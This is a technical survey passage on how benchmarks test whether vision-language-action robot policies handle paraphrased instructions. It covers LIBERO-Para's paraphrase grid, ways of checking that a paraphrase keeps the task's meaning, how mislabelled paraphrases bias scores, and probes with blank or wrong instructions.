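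If a system can speak, asking "which bowl?" should count as correct when both bowls fit the instruction and the choice matters to the user. It should not count as correct when the instruction is clear, because otherwise a system that always asked would get a perfect score without doing anything. A test that credits questions therefore needs both clear and ambiguous instructions, and separate counts of justified and needless questions. The VLAs in these benchmarks cannot ask, so their scores on ambiguous instructions mainly reflect how often they guess or remember the original task.

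### Two questions for annotators

Researchers can ask people whether a rewording sets the same task, but the answer depends on exactly what they ask. Kim and colleagues asked annotators whether the two instructions "would elicit the same successful behavior" in the Goal scene. Li and colleagues asked whether a robot that did exactly what the training instruction said "would also have done exactly the paraphrase".

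Kim and colleagues' question fits the equal-success-check standard well. It focuses annotators on the scene and on success, so they can accept "carefully turn on the stove". Its weakness is the word "elicit", because what an instruction elicits depends on the listener. A considerate person might turn on the stove after hearing "The stove is still off", but a machine that interprets the sentence literally would do nothing. An annotator who pictured one of the tested policies might even reject a good paraphrase because the policy would fail on it, although the benchmark should measure that failure. Telling annotators to imagine a cooperative and competent human listener would remove much of this uncertainty.

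Li and colleagues' question is stricter about added requirements. A robot that turned on the stove roughly would have followed "turn on the stove" but not "carefully turn on the stove", so the annotator should reject the pair. The annotator, who was one of the authors, also did not know which suite each pair came from, so had to rely mostly on the wording. These differences may partly explain why that annotator rejected about a third of the pairs, while Kim and colleagues' annotators accepted nearly all of theirs.

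Read literally, Li and colleagues' question covers only one direction of entailment. Suppose the original asks for the black bowl next to the ramekin and the paraphrase asks for "a black bowl". A robot that carried out the original would also have carried out the paraphrase, so the pair passes. But a robot that heard only the paraphrase could take the other black bowl and fail the original success check. The question catches added requirements but misses dropped ones, which can make a policy look more sensitive to wording than it is. The rule for their language-model judge covers both directions. A human annotator could cover both by also asking whether a robot that did exactly what the paraphrase says would always pass the original success check in that scene.

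## Writing paraphrases that keep the task fixed

A paraphrase has to change the wording enough to challenge the system without changing the requested outcome. LIBERO-Para is the most systematic attempt at this among the extensions of LIBERO. Kim and colleagues produced 4,092 paraphrases of the Goal suite's ten training instructions, about 400 for each. They kept the scenes and success checks unchanged, so they had to decide in advance which kinds of rewording would leave the task the same.

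### Thirteen kinds of rewording

An instruction for a robot arm has two main parts, which Kim and colleagues describe as "what to act on and how to act". In "turn on the stove", the object reference is "the stove" and the action wording is "turn on". LIBERO-Para varies the object reference in three ways and the action wording in ten.

| Part changed | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Addition | Turn on the gas stove |
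| Object | Contextual synonym | Turn on the cooktop |
| Object | Habitual synonym | Turn on the cooker |
| Action | Addition | Carefully turn on the stove |
| Action | Contextual synonym | Switch on the stove |
| Action | Habitual synonym | Fire up the stove |
| Action | Coordination | Go to the stove and turn it on |
| Action | Subordination | Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot |
| Action | Need statement | I need the stove turned on |
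| Action | Embedded imperative | Could you turn on the stove? |
| Action | Permission directive | May I have the stove turned on? |
| Action | Question directive | Is the stove heating up? |
| Action | Hint | The stove is still off |

The additions, synonyms, coordination and subordination come from the Extended Paraphrase Typology, which sorts the differences between paraphrased sentences into 26 kinds. Kim and colleagues used five of these kinds and applied three of them to both parts of the instruction, which gives eight rows of the table.

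The remaining five rows come from Ervin-Tripp's study of requests, which she called directives. She distinguished six kinds, and her examples of asking for a match include "I need a match", "May I have a match?" and "Gotta match?". The sixth kind is the plain imperative, as in "Gimme a match". LIBERO's instructions are already imperatives, so Kim and colleagues treated that kind as the starting point rather than a paraphrase.

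Some of the labels are doubtful. A habitual synonym is supposed to be a generally accepted substitute, while a contextual one only has to suit the situation. Yet the table labels "fire up the stove" habitual and "switch on the stove" contextual, and most English speakers would probably reverse them. A small difference between the results for the two kinds therefore means little. It is much easier to tell whether a paraphrase replaces the object's name.

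Adding to the object reference is also risky, because a new adjective can be false. The prompt for the language model that wrote the paraphrases forbids adding colours, sizes, shapes, materials or positions, and allows only descriptions of function or category, such as "mixing bowl" and "kitchen stove". "Gas stove" follows that rule, but if the stove in the scene is electric, the instruction refers to an appliance that isn't there.

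### Excluding changes that alter the task

Kim and colleagues kept a kind of change only if it suited instructions to a robot, preserved the meaning, was consistent with the visual and spatial facts of the scene, and produced natural English. Four of the excluded kinds could make the original success check wrong. The examples below apply each of these four to an instruction from the Goal suite.

| Excluded change | Original | Result | Problem |
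|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Put the bowl on the plate | Put the bowls on the plate | Asks for more than one bowl |
| Modal verb | Turn on the stove | You may turn on the stove | Gives permission, so leaving the stove off is also acceptable |
| Deletion | Put the wine bottle on the rack | Put the wine bottle | Fits two Goal tasks, one with the rack and one with the cabinet |
| Entailment | Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | Open the top drawer | Asks for only part of the original task |

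Entailment is the easiest of these to mistake for a paraphrase, because any robot that carries out the original instruction also carries out the shorter one. But a robot that opened the drawer and stopped would follow the shorter instruction and still fail the original check.

Other exclusions have more to do with style. Kim and colleagues left out passive commands as unnatural and spelling changes as too slight to count. These exclusions do not help keep the task fixed, and they narrow what the benchmark covers, since people make spelling mistakes when they type instructions.

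The exclusions are also not fully consistent. Kim and colleagues rejected changes of sentence type because they may alter a sentence's "directive force", meaning whether it still works as a request. However, they included questions and hints, which change the sentence type and can stop working as requests. They also rejected changes of modal verb but accepted "Could you turn on the stove?", which adds one.

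Part of this is defensible. The Extended Paraphrase Typology covers sentences in general, and turning a statement into a question usually changes what the speaker is doing. Ervin-Tripp's list contains only forms people use to make requests, so it is a better guide to which questions are safe. This argument works well for conventional requests like "Could you turn on the stove?", but less well for "Is the stove heating up?" and for hints, which depend on the situation.

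A more consistent rule would allow any sentence type that lets a listener recover the action, the object and any destination. Testers who prefer a stricter standard can apply it themselves, because LIBERO-Para labels every paraphrase by kind. Dropping all the questions and hints would still leave 3,335 instructions.

### Generating and combining the paraphrases

Kim and colleagues used one language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for four steps:

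1. **Generate.** The model rewrites one part of the instruction in one specified way and leaves the other part alone. For "turn on the stove", an object change might give "turn on the cooktop" and an action change "switch on the stove".
2. **Verify.** In a separate call, the model rejects candidates that changed the wrong part, altered the task, sound unnatural or could refer to another object in the scene.
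3. **Merge.** The model combines an accepted object change with an accepted action change, which here gives "switch on the cooktop".
4. **Verify again.** The model checks the combined instruction and also rejects it if only one of the two parts differs from the original.

According to Kim and colleagues, giving each call a single job makes the work easier for the model. It also means that each paraphrase's label comes from how the model produced it, so nobody has to classify the sentences afterwards.

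Using the same model to write and check the paraphrases is a weakness. If it wrongly treats two words as interchangeable when writing, it will probably do so again when checking. The prompts make this worse because they give the verifier the same guidelines for each kind of change as the generator, which could lead it to accept doubtful substitutions such as "cup" for "bowl". However, Kim and colleagues also reviewed the output by hand and asked human annotators to rate a sample.

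Each of the three object changes and ten action changes can occur alone, and an object change can be paired with an action change in 3 × 10 = 30 ways, which makes 43 types in total. Kim and colleagues aimed for about 100 instructions of each type and ended up with between 74 and 100.

| | Combinations | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object reference changed only | 3 | 259 |
| Action wording changed only | 10 | 870 |
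| Both changed | 30 | 2,963 |
| Total | 43 | 4,092 |

Filling the combinations evenly helps in comparing them but makes the overall success rate hard to interpret. About 72% of the instructions change both parts, and 52% replace the name of an object with a synonym. Hints are about as common as simple verb synonyms. People in a real kitchen would probably use a different mixture, so a policy's average on LIBERO-Para does not predict how often it would fail there.

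### What the grid reveals

The 43 combinations form a grid, with object changes as rows and action changes as columns. Here is a small part of it for "turn on the stove". The entries in the first row and first column are Kim and colleagues' examples, and the others combine them.

| | Action unchanged | Verb synonym | Embedded imperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object unchanged** | Turn on the stove | Switch on the stove | Could you turn on the stove? |
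| **Object synonym** | Turn on the cooktop | Switch on the cooktop | Could you turn on the cooktop? |

If a policy does well across the top row and badly across the bottom row, the new name for the stove is the likely cause, because the two instructions in each column differ only in that name. If the policy instead fails in one column, the cause is probably the action wording.

Free rewrites make it hard to isolate the effect of any one change in wording. Someone asked to rephrase "turn on the stove" might write "would you mind firing up the hob?", which changes the verb, the noun and the form of the sentence at once. Collecting hundreds of rewrites doesn't help if these changes tend to occur together. If the politest rewrites also use the most unusual nouns, a policy that fails only because of the nouns will appear to fail because of the politeness.

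The grid can also show whether two changes do more damage together than separately. Let S₀ be the success rate with the training instruction, S_A the rate with only the action wording changed, and S_O the rate with only the object reference changed. If the two losses simply add up, the rate with both changed should be

S_AO = S_A + S_O − S₀.

With invented success rates of 98% for the original, 90% for the new verb and 60% for the new noun, the predicted rate for both changes together is 52%. A measured rate of 52% would suggest that the verb and the noun cause separate problems. A rate of 20% would mean that combining them causes a further loss of 32 points. The formula is less useful for policies that already do badly, since the success rate cannot fall below zero.

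"Turn on the stove" shows why changing the verb and the noun together might hurt performance more than changing either one alone. The words "turn on" appear in only one of the ten Goal instructions, so a policy that only matches familiar words could handle "turn on the cooktop" by recognising the verb. It might also handle "switch on the stove", because the only other Goal instructions with "stove" also mention a bowl or a plate. "Switch on the cooktop" removes both clues. A tester who tried only the separate changes could conclude that the policy understands synonyms, but testing only the combination would not show that either familiar word had been enough.

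The two parts of the grid are not perfectly separate, however. Kim and colleagues measured how far each paraphrase's content words are from the original's, with 0 meaning that all the original content words are kept. Replacing only the object's name gives an average distance of 0.17 or 0.18. Questions and hints, which are supposed to change only the action wording, score slightly higher, at 0.22 and 0.20. A poor result on questions could therefore come from the missing words as well as from the indirect phrasing.

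The size of a change also varies within a single combination. "Turn on the stove" has only one object to rename, but Kim and colleagues rename two when they rewrite "put the cream cheese in the bowl" as "put the cheese spread in the vessel". Comparing paraphrases of the same original instruction avoids some of this unevenness. The grid also leaves out paraphrases that change one part in two ways, such as "carefully switch on the stove", and Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

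### Rewrites in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* also uses a language model to generate its language tests, but its three classes are much broader. *Distraction* makes the instruction longer and more conversational by adding irrelevant context. *Common sense* replaces object names with descriptions based on everyday knowledge. *Reasoning chain* changes how much reasoning the instruction requires.

These classes do not isolate single changes. The common-sense rewrite of "push the plate to the front of the stove" replaces the verb, the object and the destination, and lengthens the instruction from nine words to sixteen. If a policy fails, any of these changes could be the cause. The reasoning-chain example, "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove", does not seem to need a chain of reasoning. It mainly differs from the original by specifying an outcome instead of a movement.

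How the researchers selected the tests also affects the scores. They generated 500 language variants for each of the four suites, then removed tasks that all or most of their policies had solved. After this filtering and some balancing between classes, 1,537 of the 2,000 language tests remained. Each of the ten policies scored 1.9 to 3.8 points lower on the language tests in the final benchmark than on those in the initial set.

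The filter makes sense for a benchmark that should leave room for improvement. It is less suitable for measuring the effect of rewording, because it tends to remove the paraphrases that policies handle well. It probably also raises the share of mislabelled paraphrases. If a rewording changes the intended outcome, few policies will pass the old success check, so the rewording is likely to survive the filter.

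### Keeping every object reference

Li and colleagues were more cautious about objects. They told the language model Claude Opus 5 to preserve every object, colour, material, spatial relation and goal, and not to make vague instructions more specific. For each of 40 LIBERO tasks, the model wrote ten candidates in each of five styles: natural rewordings, synonym replacements, structural rewrites, typing errors and conversational requests.

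A different model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether each candidate was equivalent to the original. A second filter removed candidates whose sentence embedding was too far from the original's. Together they rejected 118 of the 2,000 candidates, 115 of which were rejected by the judge. Using two models is safer than using the same model to generate and check the paraphrases, although both come from the same company and may share some tendencies.

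Keeping the original object names prevents many accidental task changes, such as those that can occur when "container" replaces "bowl". But it also makes the test a weak measure of whether a policy knows other names for the same objects. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10.4 points on Li and colleagues' paraphrases of the Goal instructions, compared with about 33 on LIBERO-Para. The names preserved in Li and colleagues' paraphrases probably explain much of the gap, but LIBERO-Para also contains more indirect requests.

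The five styles still mix different changes. Structural rewrites were supposed to use a new sentence structure and also as few of the original words as possible. One result begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl", which reorders the sentence and drops the verb "pick up". If such rewrites lower performance more than synonym replacements do, the new structure may not be the only reason. The typing-error style was supposed to keep the original wording, but one example opens with "what i want is" as well as misspelling "ramekin".

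The final selection may also have increased the share of paraphrases that change the meaning. From the accepted candidates, Li and colleagues chose seven in each style by repeatedly adding the one furthest, in embedding distance, from those already chosen. This avoids near-duplicates and gives a varied test, but it also favors unusual candidates. If the judge missed some changes of meaning, many of them are probably in those candidates. A tester can reduce this risk by checking the paraphrases again after the selection.

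### Language conditions in Colosseum V2

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, tested policies on 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. Their benchmark does not use LIBERO, and it has four language conditions:

- a paraphrase of the instruction
- an instruction from another task
- random English words
- no instruction

Only the first of these keeps the request the same. Morgan and colleagues define it as a "semantically equivalent instruction" but do not describe how they wrote or checked the paraphrases. They also do not separate rewording of the action from rewording of the object, so a drop in performance in this condition shows that some rewording caused trouble, but not which kind.

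The other three conditions help check whether a policy needs its instruction, but Morgan and colleagues describe all four as "increasingly corrupted language inputs". An instruction from another task may be perfectly clear, so it does not fit that description. For the two-armed version of π0.5, success fell by 63.6% of its original level with paraphrases and by 87.8% with another task's instruction. The first drop is a fault if the paraphrases are sound. The second may be correct behaviour, because a policy that follows a changed task can fail when it is scored by the old goal.

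The smaller of Morgan and colleagues' two policies, a network called ACT, was barely affected by any of the four conditions. This makes it look like the more robust of the two, but they suspect that it ignores its instructions. Averaging the four conditions into one language score, as they do in their overview, therefore gives high scores to policies that ignore language.

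## Checking that the meaning survived

A language model sometimes changes the task when rewording an instruction, even when prompted not to. If nobody notices, the test contains a *mislabelled paraphrase*, a rewording that is counted as a paraphrase but sets a different task. Testers look for these using software that compares the two texts, a second language model, or human reviewers, each of which misses different errors.

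### An early warning from synonym attacks

Researchers in language processing encountered this problem with *adversarial attacks*, programs that search for a small edit that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label for a review from positive to negative or the reverse. One review praised a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label changed to negative. The attack counted the new label as an error, although most readers would probably agree that the new sentence isn't praise.

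Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits by TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserved the meaning of the original text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 they proposed. Earlier studies had often asked only how "similar" the two texts were. That question is too lenient, because people may call texts similar when they differ by a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

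This paper reports that 38% of automatic edits introduced grammatical errors. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites that figure as the share that altered the meaning. The original paper's evidence on meaning is a set of average ratings, which can't be converted into a percentage of bad edits.

When Morris and colleagues set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler and added a grammar checker, its success rate at fooling classifiers fell from over 80% to under 20%. Edits that changed the meaning or broke the grammar may have caused much of the classifiers' apparent weakness, though the stricter rules also left TextFooler with fewer edits to try.

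### Embedding similarity

One of those thresholds applied to *embedding similarity*. A program turns each sentence into an embedding and computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The check takes little compute and catches candidates unrelated to the original. But two instructions about bowls and plates have similar embeddings even if they ask for different outcomes.

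Li and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 between each paraphrase and its training instruction. The candidate that their language-model judge rejected for replacing careful placement with "drop" scored 0.93. Their accepted structural rewrites averaged 0.86 and conversational requests 0.81, so a threshold high enough to exclude "drop" would also have excluded the typical structural rewrite.

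Changing the name of an object can have very little effect on such scores. Kim and colleagues computed BERTScore, which compares two sentences using the embeddings of their individual words, for several paraphrases of "put the cream cheese in the bowl". "Put the cheese spread in the vessel", which renames both objects, had a distance of 0.12 from the original, while "carefully put the cream cheese in the bowl", which only adds an adverb, had a distance of 0.14. A small distance is reasonable for a true synonym, but it means testers cannot rely on the score to detect a wrong noun.

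The same weakness affects small changes outside robotics. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for p in "24 = 2p" and in "24 = 3p". The questions look almost identical, but the answer changes from 12 to 8. Alkaeed and colleagues make the same point with a patient who "has" chest pain and one who "denies" it.

A test on LIBERO shows how often embeddings match a paraphrase to the wrong task. For each of their paraphrases, Li and colleagues looked up which of the suite's ten training instructions had the closest embedding. In the Goal suite, it was the correct instruction at least 98.6% of the time for every style of paraphrase. In the Spatial suite, where the instructions differ only in the location of the bowl, it was correct for 62.9% of structural rewrites and 60.0% of conversational requests.

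### Entailment models

An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It should label "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as a contradiction. To check that two texts mean the same thing, a tester has to run the model in both directions.

Alkaeed and colleagues used this method on 200 medical exam questions, each reworded ten times by a language model. They kept a rewording if at least two of three entailment models found entailment in both directions, with a probability of at least 0.85 each way. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two language-model judges then accepted 1,753 of those, and a clinician who had not seen the judges' verdicts accepted 1,761, or 99.2%. The clinician's verdicts are better evidence, because the researchers had used the judges' verdicts to choose the 0.85 threshold, which partly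 explains why the judges agreed with the filter.

These results show that few bad rewordings got through, but not how many good ones the entailment models rejected, because nobody reviewed the 224 that failed. If the entailment models tended to reject unusual but correct phrasings, the final test would be easier than real use, and the systems being tested would look more robust than they are.

Robot instructions are also difficult to check because an entailment model takes only text as input. Without information about the scene, it may wrongly reject "cooktop" for "stove" or accept an ambiguous "container" for "bowl". Adding a description of the scene might help, but entailment models mostly learn from pairs of statements, so a tester would first have to check that they work on commands.

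### Language-model judges

A general-purpose language model can take the scene into account if its prompt describes it, and it can apply detailed rules about what counts as a change. Its usual error seems to be accepting rewordings that change the meaning. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Mini to judge whether reworded exam questions were equivalent to the originals, and compared its judgments with those of two people. The model accepted every pair that either person considered equivalent, but one person rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%.

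Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement, can hide this leniency. It measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In a check of 150 examples, Sharma and colleagues obtained kappas of 0.680 and 0.639 between their judge and two annotators, and took this as support for the judge. Liang and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.629 with the person who rejected 32% of the pairs it passed. A kappa in this range can therefore occur even when about a third of the items in a test set are bad. Testers should report the share of passed items that people reject, because those items contaminate the results.

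*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool from IBM Research that applies 68 kinds of edit to text, from typing errors to full paraphrases. Most of these edits should preserve the meaning. A language model judged whether the meaning survived in 313 pairs of original and edited texts. A judge could score well by approving texts that have hardly changed, so Tran also measured the *edit distance*, which reflects how many character changes turn one text into the other. On a normalised scale, the median distance was 0.13 for character edits and as high as 0.52 for edits written by a language model, so the judge was approving texts that had changed on the surface.

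The second safeguard is a negative control, a set of edits that the judge should reject. It is there to detect a judge that approves everything. The judge answered "same meaning" for 15% of the edits that Tran had marked as changing the content, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve it.

Edit distance complements the judge because it measures something different. Across the edits, embedding similarity correlated with the judge's verdicts at 0.57, so it would largely have repeated them. Edit distance correlated with them at −0.37. Tran describes this as nearly independent, but it is still a moderate correlation. Edit distance alone can't show whether the meaning survived, because changing "top drawer" to "middle drawer" changes the task with only a few character edits, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word.

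The evidence from *perturber* is limited because all the pairs came from six original texts. The negative control was also fairly easy, since it included edits that insert hidden instructions. The judge can miss subtler changes. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

For robot instructions, a tester could build a harder control from LIBERO itself by giving the judge false paraphrases, such as "put the bowl on the plate" for "put the bowl on the stove", or a LIBERO-Spatial instruction with the wrong landmark. The share that the judge accepted would show how often it misses the errors that matter for the benchmark.

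### Two human checks compared

Human checks can differ in their results as widely as automatic ones. Kim et al. and Li et al. each asked people to review paraphrases of LIBERO instructions that a language-model judge had already passed.

| | Kim and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases reviewed | Random 205 of 4,092 | All 240 used in the main tests |
| Suites | Goal | Spatial, Object, Goal and Long |
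| Annotators | 15, from robotics researchers to non-experts | One of the authors |
| Information about the scene | Annotators judged for the Goal scene | Author did not know the suite |
| Accepted | 204 (99.5%) by majority; 183 (89.3%) by at least 12 of 15 | 162 (67.5%) |
| Agreement between annotators | Gwet's AC1 of 0.854 | Cannot be measured |

The annotators in Kim and colleagues' study rejected 0.5% of the paraphrases by majority vote, while the author who judged the paraphrases in Li and colleagues' study rejected 32.5%. Much of this gap comes from how the studies counted rejections, because a majority vote hides individual objections. Kim and colleagues' annotators answered "no" 5.8% of the time on average. The choice of suites also matters. In Li and colleagues' study, the author rejected the paraphrases used in 20.8% of the Goal trials, but in 42.8% of the Spatial and Object trials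 with the same style of paraphrase. The fairest comparison is therefore between individual judgements on Goal, where the rejection rates were about 6% and 21%.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from Li and colleagues' stricter question, the author's lack of information about the scene and the selection of unusual paraphrases. The author may also have been strict. The author rejected typing-error paraphrases, which were supposed to keep the original words, in 36% of their trials, compared with 20% for synonym replacements. With only one annotator, it is impossible to tell whether the reader was strict or the paraphrases were bad. The author also recorded no reasons, so nobody can tell which rejected paraphrases dropped a requirement and which added one.

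Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same, but AC1 can be misleadingly high in that case. If every annotator had said "yes" to a random 94.2% of the items, any two of them would have agreed on about 89%, and AC1 would have been about 0.88, slightly higher than the reported 0.854. The reported value therefore shows that the annotators accepted almost everything, not that they agreed on which items were doubtful.

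The counts of accepted items are more informative. If annotators had accepted items at random at the same overall rate, only about two of the 205 items would have received fewer than 12 acceptances, but 22 did. Their objections were concentrated on particular items, mostly indirect requests. Kim and colleagues attribute this to annotators reading the sentence form differently, not to a change of meaning. For scoring, though, such sentences do not reliably set the original task.

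The sample is also too small to check individual kinds of paraphrase. The 205 items average fewer than five for each of LIBERO-Para's 43 combinations. If a fifth of the paraphrases in one combination were mislabelled, a random sample of five would contain none of them about a third of the time. The check supports the benchmark's overall average much better than it supports a claim about one combination, such as hints that also rename the object.

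Neither study mixed known task changes into the items. An annotator who accepted every item without reading it would have matched Kim and colleagues' majority on 204 of 205 items. Including a few dozen known task changes would have exposed such an annotator, just as the negative control in *perturber* would expose a judge that approves everything.

### How mislabelled paraphrases distort the result

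The harm that mislabelled paraphrases do depends on how many there are and how systems perform on them. Define the *paraphrase cost* as the success rate with the training instruction minus the success rate with paraphrases, in percentage points. If a share q of the paraphrase trials use mislabelled ones, then

measured cost = (1 − q) × cost on true paraphrases + q × cost on mislabelled paraphrases.

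Li and colleagues do not give this formula, but it fits their results on Goal, where they report all three costs for two policies. Solving for q with their figures gives the last column, which they do not report.

| Policy | Measured cost | Cost on accepted paraphrases | Cost on rejected paraphrases | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36.8 | 31.8 | 55.8 | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.4 | 8.6 | 17.3 | 20.7% |

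For OpenVLA, q = (36.8 − 31.8) / (55.8 − 31.8) = 5.0 / 24.0 ≈ 0.208. The q values for both policies match the share of Goal trials that used a paraphrase the author had rejected, which was 52 of 250, or 20.8%. The agreement between the policies is not independent evidence that the labels are right, because both policies received the same paraphrases. If the author was right, mislabelled paraphrases added 5.0 points to OpenVLA's performance loss and 1.8 points to OpenVLA-OFT's.

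When a paraphrase changes the task but the success check stays the same, the test usually penalizes systems that follow their instructions. A system that obeys the changed instruction fails the old check, while one that ignores it passes.

Suppose that a fifth of the instructions labelled as paraphrases change the task, as when "put the cream cheese in the bowl" becomes "put the cream cheese next to the bowl". Suppose also that two systems each succeed in 95% of trials with the training instructions, and that a system can identify the original task from the scene while ignoring the instruction.

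| Invented system | Success on true paraphrases | Scored success on mislabelled paraphrases | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every instruction | 95% | 0% | 19 points |
| Ignores language | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

Both systems handle rewording well, but these scores make the better one look fragile. A developer who trusted the scores would choose the system that ignores changes to the task.

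Some mislabelled paraphrases lower a system's score less than others, because the system can obey an added "carefully", or guess right on an ambiguous instruction, and still pass. This may be why OpenVLA-OFT lost only 17.3 points on the rejected Goal paraphrases, and so still completed the original task in most of those trials.

Li and colleagues interpret the larger drops in performance on rejected paraphrases as a sign that the policies "do follow those changes". That is possible, but the rejected paraphrases may also have had stranger wording, which could have caused failures even if the task stayed the same. Recordings of what the robots did would help settle this. The results for π0.5 fit Li and colleagues' explanation poorly. Its performance on Goal dropped by 7.2 points overall and 7.1 on the accepted paraphrases, which implies a drop of about 7.6 on the rejected ones. A policy can't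 do well on Goal without using its instruction, so if π0.5 did almost equally well on both groups, many of the supposed task changes may have been slight.

On the other suites, the labels made even less difference for OpenVLA. Its performance on Object dropped by 15.6 points with all the paraphrases and by 15.4 with only the accepted ones. Across the 210 paraphrases tested on OpenVLA, the author's labels did not correlate with the size of the drop.

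Li and colleagues also recalculated every one-paraphrase performance drop using only the accepted paraphrases, and each new value fell inside the original 95% confidence interval. For example, OpenVLA's drop on Goal shrank to 31.8 points, within an interval of 29.6 to 44.0. Their main finding, that rewording hurts OpenVLA badly, therefore does not depend on the disputed paraphrases. The researchers acknowledge the limits of this test by calling it a consistency check. The intervals are wide enough to contain a real error of several points, so a small difference between two policies could still come from mislabelling.

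The same formula gives a worst case for LIBERO-Para, where paraphrases lowered the success rate of the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal by 33.2 points. If all 22 disputed items in the human check were mislabelled, the same share (10.7%) of the whole benchmark was mislabelled, and the policy failed on every one of those items, the remaining paraphrases would still lower the success rate by about 25 points, which is most of the drop.

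## Testing whether the instruction is used at all

A policy whose performance drops only slightly when instructions are paraphrased may cope well with new wording or, if the scene reveals the task, may not use the words at all. To find out which, testers remove or replace the information in the instruction and check whether the policy still succeeds.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instruction did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance. Of the three explanations described earlier, the paper considered keyword matching unlikely, because even rewrites that replaced object names with descriptions had little effect. The researchers then removed the instruction to test whether the model generalised well across wordings or made little use of language.

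### Blank and nonsense instructions

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often with a blank instruction as with the original one, and *LIBERO-Plus* concludes that the policy behaves more like a model with no language input. Zhou and colleagues took a task from the same suite and replaced its instruction, "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", with nonsense ("fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx"). The robot still fetched the salad dressing along nearly the same path.

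In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from three policies and reported results for each suite. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on LIBERO without any instructions. The table gives the success rates from both.

| Policy | Instructions | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only model | Absent in training and testing | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
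| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed for the test | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | Removed for the test | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | Removed for the test | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

The first row shows how well a policy can do from the scene alone, so it measures the suites more than the model. With instructions, the standard model in *LangForce* scored 98.8% on Object and 97.4% on Goal. Instructions therefore made no useful difference on Object but accounted for nearly all of the success on Goal.

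These figures conflict with one detail in *LIBERO-Plus*, which names Long as the only suite where the blank instruction greatly reduced performance and suggests that long tasks force a policy to attend to language. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT kept 85.0% on Long and only 10.0% on Goal. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, also report the large drop on Goal when they describe the *LIBERO-Plus* experiment. "Long" is probably a slip for "Goal", in which case there was no large drop on Long for the paper to explain.

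### Why blank instructions are hard to interpret

A blank instruction contains no information about the task, but it is also an input that the policy never received during fine-tuning, and either fact could cause a failure. The vision-only model completed 99.6% of Object trials using only the scene, yet π0 completed only 26.8% without an instruction. π0 may have learned to depend on the instruction, or the empty input may have disrupted its movements.

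*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 then scored 43.4% on Object and 30.2% on Long, compared with 26.8% and 15.6% when Fang and colleagues gave it no instruction. "Do something" contains no more information about the task than a blank, so the difference must have another cause, such as the form of the input or the set-up of the two tests. With the paper's correction method, the same command produced 96.2% on Object but 5.4% on Goal. The missing information therefore did not make a low score on Object unavoidable.

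Results for π0.5 on Object vary even more. It scored 64.9% with a random sentence in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, and 56.6% with no instruction in the test by Fang and colleagues. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also gave no instruction and measured 22.0%. They ran only 50 trials per suite, but the resulting standard error of about 6 points is far too small to explain the gap of nearly 35 points between the two no-instruction results. OpenVLA-OFT is much more consistent on this suite, scoring 96.0% in the test by Grant and colleagues and 98.2% in the one by Fang and colleagues.

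Success with a blank instruction is also ambiguous, because a policy may do the usual task when the text is useless but still follow a usable instruction that asks for something else. Fang and colleagues found signs of this when they mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials. Without an instruction, the grasps clustered mainly around the object that the policy had learned to move in that scene. When the instruction named a different object, the grasps spread across both objects. The blank test alone would have understated how much words influenced π0.5.

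### The wrong-instruction probe

Li and colleagues gave the policy the training instruction of another task in the same suite instead of blank or nonsense text. They kept the original scene, starting positions and success check. In the trials for "turn on the stove", for example, the robot received "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" and passed only if the stove ended up on.

This *wrong-instruction probe* replaces the instruction with one for a different task but deliberately keeps the original success check. A policy that follows the new instruction therefore fails, while one that passes did not need the correct instruction. The wrong instruction is fluent and comes from the policy's training data, so strange wording cannot explain a failure. Outside Goal, however, the policy has never received that instruction in that scene, so the unfamiliar combination might still explain a failure.

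The *language share* is the fraction of a policy's success that disappears under the probe:

language share = (correct − wrong) / correct.

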